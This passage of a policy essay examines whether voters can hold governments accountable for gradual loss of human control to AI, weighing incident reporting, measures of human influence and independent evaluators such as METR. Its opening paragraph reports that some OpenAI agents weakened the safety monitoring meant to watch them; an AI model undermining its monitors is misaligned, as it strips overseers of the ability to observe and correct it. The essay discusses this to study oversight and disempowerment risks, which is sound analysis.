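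In the second case, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring that was supposed to watch them. The agents resemble an incumbent who interferes with the statistics, except that nobody elected them and OpenAI, not the government, ran the monitoring. The public knows about this because the company chose to disclose it. Companies that report their own failures may look worse than companies that don't, which gives them a reason to stop reporting.

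Serious incidents are also too rare for voters to learn much from them about a particular government. Suppose careful rules reduce the expected number in a term from four to three. A careful government would still have at least as many incidents as a careless one about 43 percent of the time.

Even a perfect record of AI incidents would miss most of a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues stress that human influence can decline while every AI system does what its owner asked. As the systems become more reliable, incidents may become less common while people hand over more decisions. A voter who took fewer incidents as good news would then be reassured while human control was declining.

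### Substitutes for what voters can't see

Several proposals would give voters, or someone acting for them, a better signal than their own experience. The table shows how well three of them meet the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Measures of human influence | Incident reporting | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct changes outcomes | No help | No help | No help |
| Voters see the outcomes that matter | Yes, if the measures are good | Accidents only | Partly |
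| In time for the vote | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Signal stands out from chance | For large shifts | Often not | Partly |
| The people whom voters judge can't shape the signal | Only if an independent body collects the data | Not if companies choose what to report | Not if companies control access |
| Voters share a standard | Possibly, with one headline figure | For a major scandal | Little help |
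| Removal hurts and brings change | No help | No help | No help |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. Economic measures would include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. For culture, researchers could track how much widely consumed content comes from AI. For politics, they could track how complex laws have become and how much AI helps write and apply them. These figures could change years before living standards do, so they would help with the worst failures in the list.

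They admit that nobody yet knows how to tell AI that makes people more capable from AI that displaces them. A company whose managers use AI to check their own decisions might look the same in the data as one whose managers approve whatever AI suggests. Politicians might also recreate Christiano's problem by, for example, requiring a human signature on every decision, which could improve the published figure without protecting what it is meant to measure.

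Voters would also have to care about the figure. In the handover example, dropping the limits raises living standards by 0.32 units by the first election. If it also lowered an index of human influence by half a unit, keeping the limits would win votes only if people valued a unit of influence at more than 0.64 units of living standards. Some people surely would, but a voter who prefers the higher living standards isn't misinformed.

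Incident reporting would work better if the law required reports to be sent to an independent body by a set deadline. As with Brazil's audits, most of the benefit might come through regulators and courts, which can also act on incidents too technical for voters to follow.

A recent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, shows both the value and the limits of independent evaluators. Irwin, Hashim and Ford describe how METR spent several months examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It found that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, neither of which ordinary voters could have learned from their own experience.

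Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping others go faster. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal. The second reason may well be sound, since publishing the details could worsen the problem under study, but voters still got a verdict without most of that evidence. If they can't tell how far an evaluator leans toward the company that gives it access, they can't correct for that bias. Legal rights of access and several evaluators with separate funding would reduce this problem, just as many newspapers are harder to silence than one.

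Rules can also directly limit how much control passes to AI, so that less depends on what voters notice. Kulveit and colleagues discuss requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. Sahoo's (2026) *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* argues that visible crises draw money and experts away from long-term risks, and proposes prevention budgets that only a supermajority could change. In his simulation, milder safeguards delay but do not prevent an irreversible loss of human capacity, which occurs after 25–35 years instead of 15–20. These figures depend on his assumptions and are weak evidence about any real country.

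Any such rule has to survive later elections. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it and the more countries gain by dropping it. They think lasting limits would need international agreement. To keep them, a government would also need voters to tolerate slower growth than they could see elsewhere, which is easier when neighboring countries have accepted the same limits.
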